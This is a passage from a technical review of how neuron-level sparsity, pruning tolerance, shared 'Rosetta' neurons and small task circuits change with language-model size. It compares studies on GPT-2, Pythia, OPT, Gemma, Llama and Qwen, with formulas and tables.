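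The trend is less regular when more models are compared. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that robustness in the Gemma-3 family peaked at 12 billion parameters, and that the 27-billion model broke down at much milder pruning. Among four models of about 30 billion parameters, removing 30% of the weights raised the loss on mathematics by between 0.02 nats (OLMo-3-32B) and 4.04 nats (Gemma-3-27B). They also tried to predict pruning damage from a model's size, training data and unpruned loss. When they tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, larger than those used for fitting, a median curve that ignored all three factors was three to seven times more accurate. *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic* (2026) likewise finds that model family matters more than size for text-embedding models, although larger vision models tolerated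 more pruning.

Whether a larger model tolerates pruning better than a smaller one can depend on the pruning method. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) reports that deleting the smallest 50% of weights raised perplexity on Wikipedia text to 200 in OPT-125M and to 1,818 in the ten times larger OPT-1.3B. With SparseGPT, the perplexities were 37 and 17. The Gemma-3 result therefore also calls for caution, because Cheng and colleagues deleted the smallest weights there too. On Gemma-3-4B at 50% sparsity, that method raised the mathematics loss by 7.0 nats, while Wanda, which also considers the size of each weight's input, raised it by only 0.48.

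Comparing each pruned model with its own original is a separate difficulty. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, pruned models gradually during training and compared them with ordinary models of other sizes. They fitted the loss as

L = [a(1 − S)^b + c] × N^(−β) + (a term for training data) + (a constant)

where S is the share of weights removed, N is the number of nonzero weights left, and a, b, c and β are fitted constants. S appears only in the square brackets, so a given sparsity multiplies the size term by the same factor in small and large models. A model with 75% of its weights removed performed about as well as an ordinary one with 2.15 times as many nonzero weights. Since it had started with four times as many, pruning cost it nearly half of its effective size, whatever that size was.

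Frantar and colleagues' language-model runs covered only 1.3 to 85 million nonzero weights, though their formula's predictions were also close for a 2.3-billion-parameter model pruned by 75%. They suggest that the SparseGPT result probably reflects how well large trained models withstand disturbance, rather than how sparse they can inherently be made.

### Why tolerance of pruning is a different claim

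Even a reliable trend in pruning tolerance would not show how many inputs a neuron depends on, because the two experiments remove different things. A neuron in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 input weights, one for each dimension of the stream, but up to 377,600 upstream components. If someone sets 800 of those weights to zero, almost all the upstream components can still affect the neuron through the other 800, because each component typically writes to all 1,600 dimensions.

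A neuron can also have dense weights but sparse dependencies. If its input vector is the sum of 40 upstream output vectors, it may depend mainly on those 40 components, yet nearly all of its 1,600 weights will be nonzero.

Moderate pruning doesn't require any special structure either. If a neuron's input weights follow a Gaussian distribution centered at zero, the half with the largest magnitudes accounts for 93% of the squared length of its input weight vector. The same effect made random inputs look sparse in the neuron-level test.

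A model can also tolerate pruning because it is redundant, even if its neurons don't have sparse dependencies. If a large model had two copies of every neuron, deleting one copy of each and doubling the other's output would leave its predictions unchanged. The model would tolerate a lot of pruning, but each remaining neuron could still combine information from thousands of sources. Pruning research therefore bears more directly on the variance curve in Knittel and Pfister's experiment than on the relevance curve. If larger models do withstand generic pruning better, that could partly explain why the gap closes earlier in GPT-2 large and XL.

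Models can also compensate for damage while they run, which affects any test that measures only the output. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied this in six Pythia models, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", whose correct continuation is "Mary". They disabled some of the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) that retrieve the correct name, and compared models at the point where this had removed 0.5 logits of the heads' direct contribution to the output. Logits are the unit of a model's raw output scores. The rest of the network made up for the entire loss in the 410-million-parameter model, but about 0.38 logits remained lost in the 12-billion-parameter model.

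Part of the difference came from later heads that normally lower the score of the retrieved name. When the retrieval signal weakens, these heads lower the score less, which offsets some of the damage. They normally lowered it by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so the largest model could recover less this way. Its other attention heads also compensated less on balance. When Gupta and colleagues instead disabled a random half of the eligible heads, the amount of repair showed no steady trend with model size.

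These experiments tested attention heads rather than FFN neurons, and on only one task, so they don't show that the same thing happens in GPT-2 under Knittel and Pfister's masks. But they suggest another way the transition could move without any change in dependency sparsity. If the rest of a larger network compensates for less of the damage, perplexity will start to climb at a higher retained fraction, even when each neuron's input signal is just as well preserved.

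## Neuron activity and selectivity from 70 million to 66 billion parameters

Knittel and Pfister measured dependencies only in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Studies of larger models have measured two simpler properties of FFN neurons: how many are active on a token, and how selective they are, meaning how narrow a range of text activates them. Neither property is dependency sparsity, but activity limits how many of a neuron's inputs contribute on a given token, and selectivity affects whether a person reading those inputs can tell what each one represents.

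### Dead and inactive neurons in ReLU models

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) counted nonzero activations in T5, a family of text-to-text models from Google. T5's neurons use the nonlinearity ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative value, so a neuron can be called active when its output is nonzero. In T5-Base, only 3.0% of activations were nonzero on average. Larger T5 models were sparser, whether they were deeper or wider. The study also found sparse activations in networks trained on random labels or random inputs, so sparsity alone doesn't mean that each neuron represents something.

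*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) studied OPT, a family of ReLU models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons were dead, meaning they never activated on a large and varied collection of text. These layers were all in the first half of the network, where many of the living neurons detected single tokens or short sequences of them. Both dead neurons and token detectors were more common in larger models.

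The share of a layer's neurons active on an average token depends on both the share that are dead and how often the rest fire. If a fraction d is dead and each living neuron fires on a fraction f of tokens, the active share is (1 − d) × f. A layer with 70% dead neurons whose living neurons fire on 20% of tokens has 6% active, the same as a layer with no dead neurons in which each fires on 6% of tokens. The number of living neurons can also grow while their share shrinks. If 70% of the 36,864 neurons in an OPT-66B layer are dead, about 11,000 remain, more than three times the total in an OPT-125M layer. Some neurons counted as dead may also respond to rare text that the collection didn't contain.

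Dead neurons would lower the retained fraction in Knittel and Pfister's test even if the connections among living neurons stayed the same, because a dead neuron's activation never varies and masking it has no effect. If 40% of a neuron's upstream components were dead and it depended on 10% of the living ones, its retained fraction would be 6% instead of 10%. When repeating the test on a large ReLU model, it would therefore help to also report the fraction among living neurons.

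### Almost no effect of size up to 1.2 billion parameters

Many recent models use smoother nonlinearities such as SiLU, which gives small negative outputs where ReLU gives zero. Almost no activation is then exactly zero, so researchers have to decide which ones are small enough to ignore. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) base this decision on the model's performance. For each token, they drop the neurons that add the shortest vectors to the residual stream. They set each layer's cutoff so that the relative error in the layer's output is the same in every layer, and raise that error until perplexity is 1% higher than in the intact model. They count the remaining neurons as active.

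Luo and colleagues trained ReLU and SiLU models at five sizes each, keeping the ratio of width to depth roughly constant, and tracked the share of active neurons during training. This share fell with more training data in ReLU models and rose in SiLU models. It levelled off in both cases, and the researchers fitted a formula to estimate the value it would approach with unlimited data.

| Parameters (without embeddings) | Active share, ReLU | Active share, SiLU |
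|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 6.1% | 40.9% |
| 0.2 billion | 6.7% | 39.0% |
| 0.4 billion | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| 0.8 billion | 7.2% | 38.3% |
| 1.2 billion | 7.8% | 38.2% |
| 2.4 billion | 6.5% | not trained |

From 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, the share of active neurons rises by 1.7 percentage points with ReLU and falls by 2.7 with SiLU. In the later 2.4-billion-parameter ReLU model, the share is most of the way back down, which suggests that the rise was noise or an artefact of the fit. At any one size, the share differs five- to sevenfold between ReLU and SiLU models, although they perform about equally well.

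Luo and colleagues also compared pairs of models on the share of neurons that each of 71,549 vocabulary tokens activates, and found that most tokens activate a similar share at every size. They suggest that neurons specialise in the same proportions whatever the model's size, which would explain the flat trend, but they didn't test this assumption. The agreement is an average over layers, and the distribution of firing rates in the first and last layers did change with size.

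The share of active neurons settles faster in small models, so comparing models after the same amount of training can create an apparent effect of size. The fitted curves put the share after 100 billion tokens at 6.7% for the 0.1-billion-parameter ReLU model and 9.2% for the 1.2-billion-parameter one, a difference wider than their eventual gap.

### Tolerated sparsity in models of up to 32 billion parameters

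In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) studied fully trained models from three families with gated feed-forward blocks: Gemma3, LLaMA3 and Qwen2.5. For each token, they keep just enough of the largest activations in a layer to make up a fixed fraction p of the summed absolute values, and set the rest to zero. They lower p until the model's average accuracy on nine question-answering and text-completion tasks falls to 99% of its original value. They call the share of activations set to zero at that point the critical sparsity.

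In Gemma3, critical sparsity rises with each increase in model size. The last two columns in the table below are calculated from the published percentages and layer widths.

| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Critical sparsity | Neurons kept per layer | Neurons kept in the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 26 | 6,912 | 50.2% | 3,400 | 89,000 |
| Gemma3-4B | 34 | 10,240 | 58.6% | 4,200 | 144,000 |
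| Gemma3-12B | 48 | 15,360 | 69.5% | 4,700 | 225,000 |
| Gemma3-27B | 62 | 21,504 | 74.1% | 5,600 | 345,000 |

The share of neurons needed on a token roughly halves from the smallest model to the largest, while the number needed almost quadruples. Critical sparsity rises less in LLaMA3, from 44% at 1 billion parameters to 52% at 8 billion. In Qwen2.5 it changes irregularly, with 47% at 0.5 billion, 71% at 3 billion, 61% at 7 billion, 72% at 14 billion and 66% at 32 billion. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that this is because depth and width don't grow together in the Qwen family. They expect frontier models to be sparser still, but that is a loose extrapolation, since critical sparsity rises steeply in only one of the three families and goes up and down in another.

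Instruction tuning strengthens the trend in Gemma3. The tuned 27-billion-parameter model tolerates 84% sparsity and keeps about 3,400 neurons per layer, no more than the tuned 1-billion-parameter model. The paper describes the effect of tuning as consistent across model families, but in its own results, critical sparsity fell after tuning in four of the six Qwen2.5 sizes. The paper also tests Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of the 128 experts in each layer for each token. Critical sparsity within the experts was comparable to that of dense models, though some experts tolerated notably more.

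### Why the studies disagree

The four studies define an active neuron differently, and this alone can change the result.

| Study | Models | What counts as inactive | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* | T5 (ReLU) | activation of exactly zero on this token | larger models sparser |
| *Neurons in Large Language Models* | OPT, 125M to 66B (ReLU) | never active on any token | more dead neurons in larger models |
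| Luo and colleagues | own models, 0.1B to 2.4B (ReLU), 0.1B to 1.2B (SiLU) | removable on this token at a 1% rise in perplexity | almost none |
| Szatkowski and colleagues | Gemma3, LLaMA3, Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 32B (gated, smooth) | removable on this token at a 1% loss of accuracy | larger models usually tolerate more |

Luo and colleagues counted 61% fewer neurons as active in their 0.8-billion-parameter ReLU model than they would have by counting all nonzero activations. The two counts may follow different trends as model size increases, because a larger model could have more exact zeros and fewer tiny positive values, or the reverse.

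Removing activations affects perplexity and accuracy differently. When Luo and colleagues allowed perplexity to rise by 10% instead of 1%, average accuracy on commonsense tasks stayed within half a percentage point of the intact model's, while reading comprehension fell by 3.6 points. Three of the five commonsense tasks are also among the nine that Szatkowski and colleagues used. A multiple-choice answer changes only when another option scores higher, so a model that scores the right answer well above the others can lose many activations before its accuracy drops. If larger models have wider margins between options, critical sparsity would rise with size even if the share of neurons carrying information stayed the same.

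One measurement by Szatkowski and colleagues avoids this problem. Without removing any activations, they computed the effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the activations vary in. As a share of the number of neurons, it fell with model size in Gemma3 and LLaMA3, which suggests that larger models are more redundant. But the gate outputs had a similar effective rank to the full activations and still tolerated less removal, so effective rank is only loosely related to how much can be removed.

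For models with smooth nonlinearities, the conflict comes mostly from comparing different size ranges. Luo and colleagues' SiLU models become slightly sparser up to 1.2 billion parameters, their largest size, and so does Qwen2.5 between 0.5 and 1.5 billion. Gemma3's increase of 24 points occurs between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters.

The ReLU results are harder to reconcile, since T5 and OPT become sparser as they grow while Luo and colleagues' models stay about the same. Model shape doesn't explain the difference. In tests on a ReLU model with 0.1 billion parameters, Luo and colleagues found that increasing the ratio of width to depth raises the share of active neurons, up to a ratio of about 114. OPT's ratio grows from 64 in the smallest model to 144 in the largest, which should make the largest model less sparse. Other possible causes are training data and the difference between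 counting zeros and counting removable neurons.

In gated models above a billion parameters, the share of neurons that matter on a given token probably falls as model size increases, though not in every family. The decline is clearest in Gemma3's base models, but even there the number of such neurons grows with size.

### Looking for known features

Activity measurements don't show what the neurons respond to. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used sparse probing to study this in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the text has some feature, such as being written in French. A sparse probe is limited to k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 works well, a single neuron carries most of the information about the feature.

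The study tested more than 100 features in ten categories. Early layers tended to represent each feature with a combination of neurons that also helped represent other features, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to one feature of the context. On average, representations became sparser as models grew, meaning that fewer neurons were enough to detect a feature. Some features gained a dedicated neuron only in larger models, some split into finer features with their own neurons, and others stayed the same or changed without a clear pattern.

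Part of the average trend could come from larger models having more neurons to choose from. Pythia-70M has 2,048 neurons per layer and Pythia-6.9B has 16,384, so the best neuron in a layer of the larger model is chosen from eight times as many candidates. Sparse probing also tests only for features the researchers list, so it can miss neurons that respond to other features. Larger models probably have more of these neurons.

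### Neurons that recur across models

Dravid and colleagues compare models with each other instead of using the list. They call a neuron that recurs in independently trained models a Rosetta Neuron. If two networks with different designs and training runs each have a neuron that fires on the same passages, the neurons probably reflect something in the text rather than an accident of training.

The researchers pair models of similar size, such as Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, and run the same text through both. The models may split the text into different tokens, so the researchers keep only the token boundaries that both models share. If one model splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness" and the other into "un", "happi" and "ness", the comparison uses "un" and "happiness" and averages the second model's activations over "happi" and "ness". As before, two neurons count as a pair only if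 each is the other's best match by correlation.

This rule sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can match even if they are only weakly correlated. To check whether the rule's strictness matters, Dravid and colleagues also accepted pairs in which each neuron was among the other's k best matches. This gave more pairs, but their number grew similarly with model size. Untrained networks, used as a control, produced few matches at any size. For a second control, they shuffled the text positions for one of the two trained models, which preserves how often and how strongly each neuron fires but breaks the link to the text. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, again without a systematic trend.

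With the real pairs, the number of shared neurons R followed a power law in the average number of neurons N of the two models:

R = c × N^α

The exponent α is also between about 0.5 and 0.7 for the stricter counts of neurons shared by three families. For example, if α is 0.6 and a hypothetical small model has 40,000 neurons, 4,000 of them shared, then a model with 50 times as many neurons has 50^0.6, or about 10.5, times as many shared ones. The shared neurons increase to about 42,000 out of 2 million, but their share falls from 10% to about 2%. The neurons without a counterpart increase from 36,000 to about 1.96 million, a factor of 54.

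The fits are close, with an R² of around 0.99, but each curve is fitted to only three to six model pairs. A straight line on logarithmic axes will fit three steadily rising counts quite well even if the true relation is not a power law. The similar exponents across several family combinations are better evidence. DINOv3 is an exception among the image models. It showed no steady increase in shared neurons, although its predecessor DINOv2 did. Dravid and colleagues suspect that the cause is the extra constraints DINOv3's training placed on its intermediate representations. If so, the law depends on how a model is trained as well as on its size. The study included only base language models, so the effect of instruction tuning is unknown.

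### A capacity model of the slow growth

Their explanation treats the network as dividing a limited budget among features. They model the importance w of the feature at rank r as a power law, proportional to r^(−β) with β greater than 1. Each feature's isolation score s is the variance it contributes to its best neuron divided by the variance from everything else in that neuron. At s = 3, the feature accounts for three quarters of the neuron's variance.

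Isolating a feature is useful, but with diminishing returns, so the model uses a logarithm. The network then solves

maximise Σ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The budget grows in proportion to the number of neurons N, because the total variance of the activations does. In the best allocation, a little more isolation is worth equally much for every feature that receives any, so wᵣ/(1 + sᵣ) has the same value for all of them. This gives

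sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero beyond it. Putting this back into the budget shows that r₀ grows as N^(1/β). The number of features above any fixed isolation score grows at the same rate, which is slower than N because β is greater than 1.

With β = 2, for example, quadrupling the neurons doubles the cutoff, say from rank 100 to rank 200. The number of features with s of at least 3 then doubles from 50 to 100. The feature at rank 50 also gets cleaner, as its s rises from 3 to 15. In the model, the correlation between its best neurons in two independently trained networks is s/(1 + s), so it increases from 0.75 to 0.94. Adding neurons therefore produces more shared neurons and makes the existing ones more selective, while less important features stay mixed together.

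The measured exponents correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2. However, Dravid and colleagues did not measure β independently, and slower-than-proportional growth follows directly from assuming that β exceeds 1. They also ran simulations in which the matching procedure recovered the predicted exponents, but they gave the artificial neurons the isolation scores that the theory predicts. The simulations therefore test the algebra and the matching, but not whether real networks allocate capacity this way. The prediction that shared and unshared neurons increasingly differ in selectivity is a better test, because the exponents alone don't imply it.

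### Two populations drifting apart

To test it in language models, they measured how similar each neuron's output vector is to the vectors the model uses to score tokens. They computed the excess kurtosis of these similarities, which is zero for a bell curve and high when a few tokens stand out. In Pythia, average excess kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta Neurons, while for other neurons it declined and stayed near zero. OPT and Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern.

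The kurtosis reflects which tokens a neuron promotes, not what activates it. A neuron that cleanly detects one feature could therefore score near zero if only later neurons use its output. Some of the unshared neurons may be easier to understand than their kurtosis suggests.

Dravid and colleagues used passages from the Pile to choose a Rosetta Neuron in Pythia-6.9B that seemed to respond to JavaScript. They then used its average activation to select functions from a collection of code in six programming languages, stopping when they had as much text as the collection has JavaScript. The selection matched the JavaScript subset almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and omissions) of 0.98. An unshared neuron from the same layer, chosen by the same rule, also responded to PHP and other web code. It scored 0.09, hardly better than the 0.06 of a random selection.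 The difference is large, but the comparison involves only one neuron of each kind.

In larger Pythia models, the passages that most strongly activate the shared neurons, called Rosetta Neurons, come more often from code and mathematics and less often from general prose, even though all Pythia models were trained on the same text. Random samples of unshared neurons showed no such shift. This fits the capacity model, in which rarer features get their own neurons only when a language model has enough neurons.

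### What this means for a neuron's inputs

In larger models, a later neuron probably receives input from a smaller share of its upstream neurons on any one token, in addition to any reduction from dependency sparsity. But most upstream neurons are hard to interpret, and their share grows with model size. If the important inputs were a random sample of all neurons, a researcher who inspected 100 of them in the worked example above would find about ten with a counterpart in another model in the small network, and about two in the large one.

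Important inputs may not be a random sample of neurons. According to the capacity model, Rosetta Neurons represent important features, so later neurons may rely on them more than on other neurons. But Knittel and Pfister's relevance score ranks an input low if it matters only on rare text, as a JavaScript neuron does, so their method could remove some of the most readable inputs first.

Existing data could show which effect is stronger. Dravid and colleagues matched neurons in GPT-2 models with 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters, three of the four GPT-2 sizes that Knittel and Pfister tested. One would only need to compare the share of Rosetta Neurons among each model's highest-ranked inputs with their share among all its neurons.

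## Circuits of a few hundred neurons in 2 to 9 billion parameter models

Models several times larger than GPT-2 XL can do a narrow task with very few of their neurons. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 of the roughly 459,000 FFN neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B are enough for it to make a verb agree with its subject. The size of this circuit depends heavily on how one defines and ranks the neurons.

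### The task and the ranking

Each example is a pair of unfinished sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The correct next verb is "does" after "The athlete that the managers like" and "do" after "The athletes that the managers like". The score m is again the model's output for the correct verb minus its output for the other form. The four sentence templates come from *Sparse Feature Circuits* by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), who considered neurons too polysemantic to be good building blocks for circuits.

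Arora and colleagues estimate how much m would change if one neuron's activation moved from its value on the second sentence to its value on the first. They average this estimate over 300 pairs per template and keep the k highest-scoring neurons. They then mean-ablate all the other neurons and measure faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. They don't ablate the attention heads, so the circuit includes all of them as well as the k neurons.

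A neuron also counts once for each token position where it appears. One layer-19 neuron that responds to plural subjects appears at three positions in a larger, 500-node circuit for one of the templates, so it counts three times. The number of distinct neurons is therefore somewhat lower than the reported size.

### Before or after the down-projection

An FFN block in Llama 3.1 8B computes 14,336 neuron activations per token, then multiplies them by the down-projection matrix to get the 4,096 numbers it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features treated those 4,096 outputs as the neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations instead and found circuits about 100 times smaller.

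Suppose a single neuron signals a plural subject. Before the down-projection, this signal is one number. Afterwards it is spread over all 4,096 outputs, which also contain contributions from many other neurons, so preserving the signal means keeping a large share of the outputs. As a related reason, Arora and colleagues suggest that the nonlinearity encourages training to align features with individual neurons because it acts on each activation separately, while nothing similar ties a feature to an individual output dimension.

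### How RelP ranks neurons

Arora and colleagues first ranked neurons with integrated gradients. This method moves a neuron's activation in ten steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other, computes the slope of m at each step, and multiplies the average slope by the total change in activation. It needs ten backward passes (calculations from the output back towards the input), and the slopes can be noisy in deep models.

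They then switched to RelP, short for relevance patching, which needs only one backward pass:

1. Run the model on the sentence as usual and store all intermediate values.
2. Replace the nonlinear operations with multiplication by constants. Normalisation becomes division by its stored value, and an attention head becomes a weighted sum with its stored weights. The nonlinearity SiLU multiplies its input x by a number s(x) between 0 and 1, so RelP holds s(x) fixed.
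3. Halve the slopes wherever the model multiplies two values, as a gated neuron does. If the values are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but multiplying each value by its slope and adding gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Halving restores 12.
4. Compute the slope of m with respect to each neuron's activation in this simplified model, and multiply it by the difference in that activation between the two sentences.

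Step 2 helps because an ordinary gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. SiLU reaches its lowest value, −0.28, at about x = −1.28, where its gradient is zero. An ordinary gradient would therefore assign zero attribution to anything that contributed to x. RelP instead uses the multiplier s(x) = 0.22, and 0.22 × −1.28 gives the actual output of −0.28. Arora and colleagues use the simplified model only for ranking, and test the resulting circuits in the original model.

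Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, checked RelP against activation patching, which replaces each activation in turn and measures the real effect. For FFN outputs in GPT-2 large, on 100 prompts of the "Mary and John" kind, RelP's scores had a correlation of 0.956 with the real effects, compared with 0.006 for a single ordinary gradient. They summed the scores within each output vector before comparing, so this doesn't directly test the ranking of individual neurons.

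RelP's advantage also depends on which units make up the circuit. Arora and colleagues tested it on a benchmark whose circuits consist of whole attention heads and FFN blocks. There, its average error in Llama 3.1 was 0.08, the same as the best method based on ordinary gradients.

### Results with about 200 neurons

With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. A six-token sentence has 2.75 million combinations of neuron and position, so the circuit contains less than 0.01% of them. Because completeness was nearly perfect, a second group of neurons probably could not do the same job.

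Arora and colleagues compared these circuits with ones built from sparse autoencoder features. Neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than feature circuits to perform as well under integrated gradients, but not under RelP. The comparison may slightly favour the autoencoders, because they reproduce a model's activations imperfectly and Arora and colleagues allowed the leftover error, a whole vector, to enter a circuit as a single node.

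Even a small circuit can be hard to interpret. An automatic labelling system described the layer-19 neuron for plural subjects as responding to the Portuguese word "podem" when its activation is positive and to "direct references to objects or concepts" when it is negative. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

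Paired sentences are easy to write for grammar but not for most other behaviour, so they also ranked neurons using only the original sentences, scoring each neuron by its whole activation times its slope. Activations again gave considerably smaller circuits than the other representations, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. However, the evaluation still used the difference between the two verbs, so it tested only one contrast.

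They also removed connections between neurons, which comes closer to measuring dependency sparsity. They started with the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and reached over 80% faithfulness by keeping only the strongest connections, roughly 100,000 of them. That is about 100 connections per neuron, even after focusing on one task had narrowed the candidates.

### Why one neuron needs more inputs than a task needs neurons

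Knittel and Pfister needed about 10% of a neuron's inputs for high fidelity in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. If the same share applied to Llama 3.1 8B, a last-layer neuron would need about 57,500 inputs, almost 300 times the size of the agreement circuit. Both figures could be right, because contrasting two sentences cancels whatever the two sentences have in common.

Leaving aside a small change in normalisation, the difference in a neuron's pre-activation between sentences x and x′ is

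z(x) − z(x′) = Σ (w · uₛ)[cₛ(x) − cₛ(x′)]

where cₛ is the activation of upstream component s and w · uₛ is its virtual weight. Components with equal activations on both sentences drop out, whatever their weights. Both athlete sentences are in English, contain a relative clause and are about sport, so a component that tracks only these facts contributes nothing to the difference. In a general corpus, the language, subject and sentence structure all vary, and reproducing the neuron's activity requires the components that track them.

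Mean ablation makes this difference larger. Arora and colleagues average over task sentences, so an ablated neuron still supplies the activity common to those sentences. Knittel and Pfister average over a varied corpus, so an ablated component also loses its information about language and subject.

A neuron can also take part in many tasks. If it uses 40 inputs in each of 1,000 situations, with little overlap, it needs tens of thousands of inputs over a whole corpus. Repeating Knittel and Pfister's test on agreement sentences, with averages from those sentences, would check this explanation directly. The retained fraction should fall sharply. If it didn't, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete.

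### Tracing a two-step answer

Arora and colleagues also studied the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", the model has to connect Dallas with Texas and Texas with its capital. Anthropic researchers had earlier used learned features to trace this task in a Claude model. Arora and colleagues used no contrasting prompt and instead attributed the summed scores of the five most likely next tokens. They kept each neuron responsible for at least 0.5% of the total, which left 257 neurons.

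They had to exclude 12 other neurons by hand because they appeared in every circuit, on every dataset and at many positions. A paired comparison would probably have cancelled most of these neurons' contribution.

They picked 23 neurons with meaningful labels from the 257 and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "state" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Scaling changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". In a wider test on 50 questions, changing one layer-23 neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of them.

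These experiments show that the chosen neurons influence the answer. They are a weaker test of the whole circuit than the agreement experiment was because the researchers picked the neurons partly by label and could choose a different factor for each group.

Their work on addition includes a better safeguard against chance findings. Over 10,000 sums, they found neurons whose attribution scores closely tracked each possible final digit. One neuron separated sums ending in 1 from the rest with an AUROC of 0.999, although its automatic label describes the word "and" before lists. As a control, they searched for neurons that track the remainder after division by numbers such as 3 or 7, because ordinary decimal addition doesn't require those remainders. The AUROCs stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, close to chance.

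### Switching on a task with a few dozen units

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, also change a model's behaviour through very few units. Their "neurons" are attention output dimensions at the last token, not FFN neurons. They give a model an input such as "Ecuador" without explaining the task, and try to make it answer "Quito" by altering only a small set of those dimensions.

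They first measure how each dimension's average activation differs between prompts with ten worked examples and prompts with none. Using slopes much like RelP's, they estimate which of these differences would most increase the right answer's score. An optimiser then repeatedly revises which dimensions to alter and by how much. During the test, they give the model no examples and add a fixed amount to each chosen dimension.

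The revision matters because the effects aren't additive. If a model multiplies two values a and b, raising them by d and e adds ae + bd + de to the product. Testing the two changes separately misses de. Knittel and Pfister's relevance score can't capture such interactions either.

The table gives average accuracy on six tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt, such as naming a capital or translating a word.

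| | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate dimensions | 86,016 | 69,632 | 147,456 |
| 64 dimensions as a share | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.04% |
| No intervention | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| 64, first estimate only | 66% | 72% | 53% |
| 64, after revision | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Thousands, first estimate only | 84% | 88% | 80% |
| Thousands, after revision | 90% | 89% | 89% |

Here "thousands" means the number of dimensions in the residual stream, between 2,560 and 4,096. Often 4 to 32 dimensions were enough to produce the right behaviour. A July 2026 abstract by Ernst and colleagues gives a minimum of 0.01% of neurons, which would be about 15 dimensions in Qwen 3 8B.

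Targeted selection therefore still helps in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, especially when the set is small. In Qwen, revision adds 34 percentage points with 64 dimensions but only 9 with thousands. Knittel and Pfister saw the opposite in GPT-2, where the advantage of targeted selection shrank at the lowest retained fractions. The chosen units have different roles in the two experiments, though. Knittel and Pfister disable everything else and let the errors build up, while Ernst and colleagues leave the rest of the model intact and only have to push it towards a task it can already do.

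Part of the improvement also comes from tuning the strength of each change separately, since the first estimate uses one scale for all of them. The main results don't include a baseline of 64 random dimensions with individually tuned strengths, which would show how much the choice of dimensions matters.

A second experiment by Ernst and colleagues, on steering the content of longer answers, suggests that some of the chosen dimensions are generic. In Gemma 2 9B, they examined 150 successfully steered concepts, each with its own set of 256 dimensions. The same 81 dimensions appeared in more than 80% of the sets, so they made up at least a quarter of each set on average. In both Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 1,024 dimensions steered about as well as a set the size of the residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions in the smaller model and 3,584 in the larger. Relative to the residual stream, 1,024 dimensions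 is a smaller share in the larger model, but the experiment covered only these two models, and a language model judged the answers.

### Method and training against model size

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement experiment on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the 2B model, using activations instead of FFN outputs again made circuits about 100 times smaller at comparable faithfulness and completeness. For the 9B model, they describe the pattern as consistent and the activation circuits as substantially smaller, but give no factor. They plot the curves but don't state how many neurons either model needs, so the numbers they report don't establish whether circuit size changes between 2 and 9 billion parameters.

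Changing the units that make up a circuit can change its size by a factor of 100, which is more than any effect of model size measured so far. The retained fraction at which targeted selection loses its advantage roughly doubles from GPT-2 small to XL, and the number of neurons that Gemma3 needs per token rises about fourfold from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Comparing an older circuit of FFN outputs in a small model with a newer circuit of activations in a large model could easily make larger models seem far sparser, even if the whole difference came from the method. Using one method throughout doesn't fully solve the problem, because circuit sizes, like retained fractions, are overestimated where the ranking works less well.

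Circuit size also depends on the stage of training and the choice of threshold. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used RelP to follow subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B. At each stage, they looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons at the subject's position that passed two tests. Mean-ablating the set had to remove at least half of the preference for the correct verb, and swapping in activations from the opposite sentence had to produce at least half of the effect of changing the subject itself. The set had 42 neurons after 8,000 training steps, 21 after 18,000 and 41 after 50,000. Accuracy was 99% at step 2,000 and ended at 95%, so circuit size can change twofold while behaviour stays nearly the same. These counts are estimates, because Yao and colleagues tested only powers of two as set sizes and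 interpolated between them.

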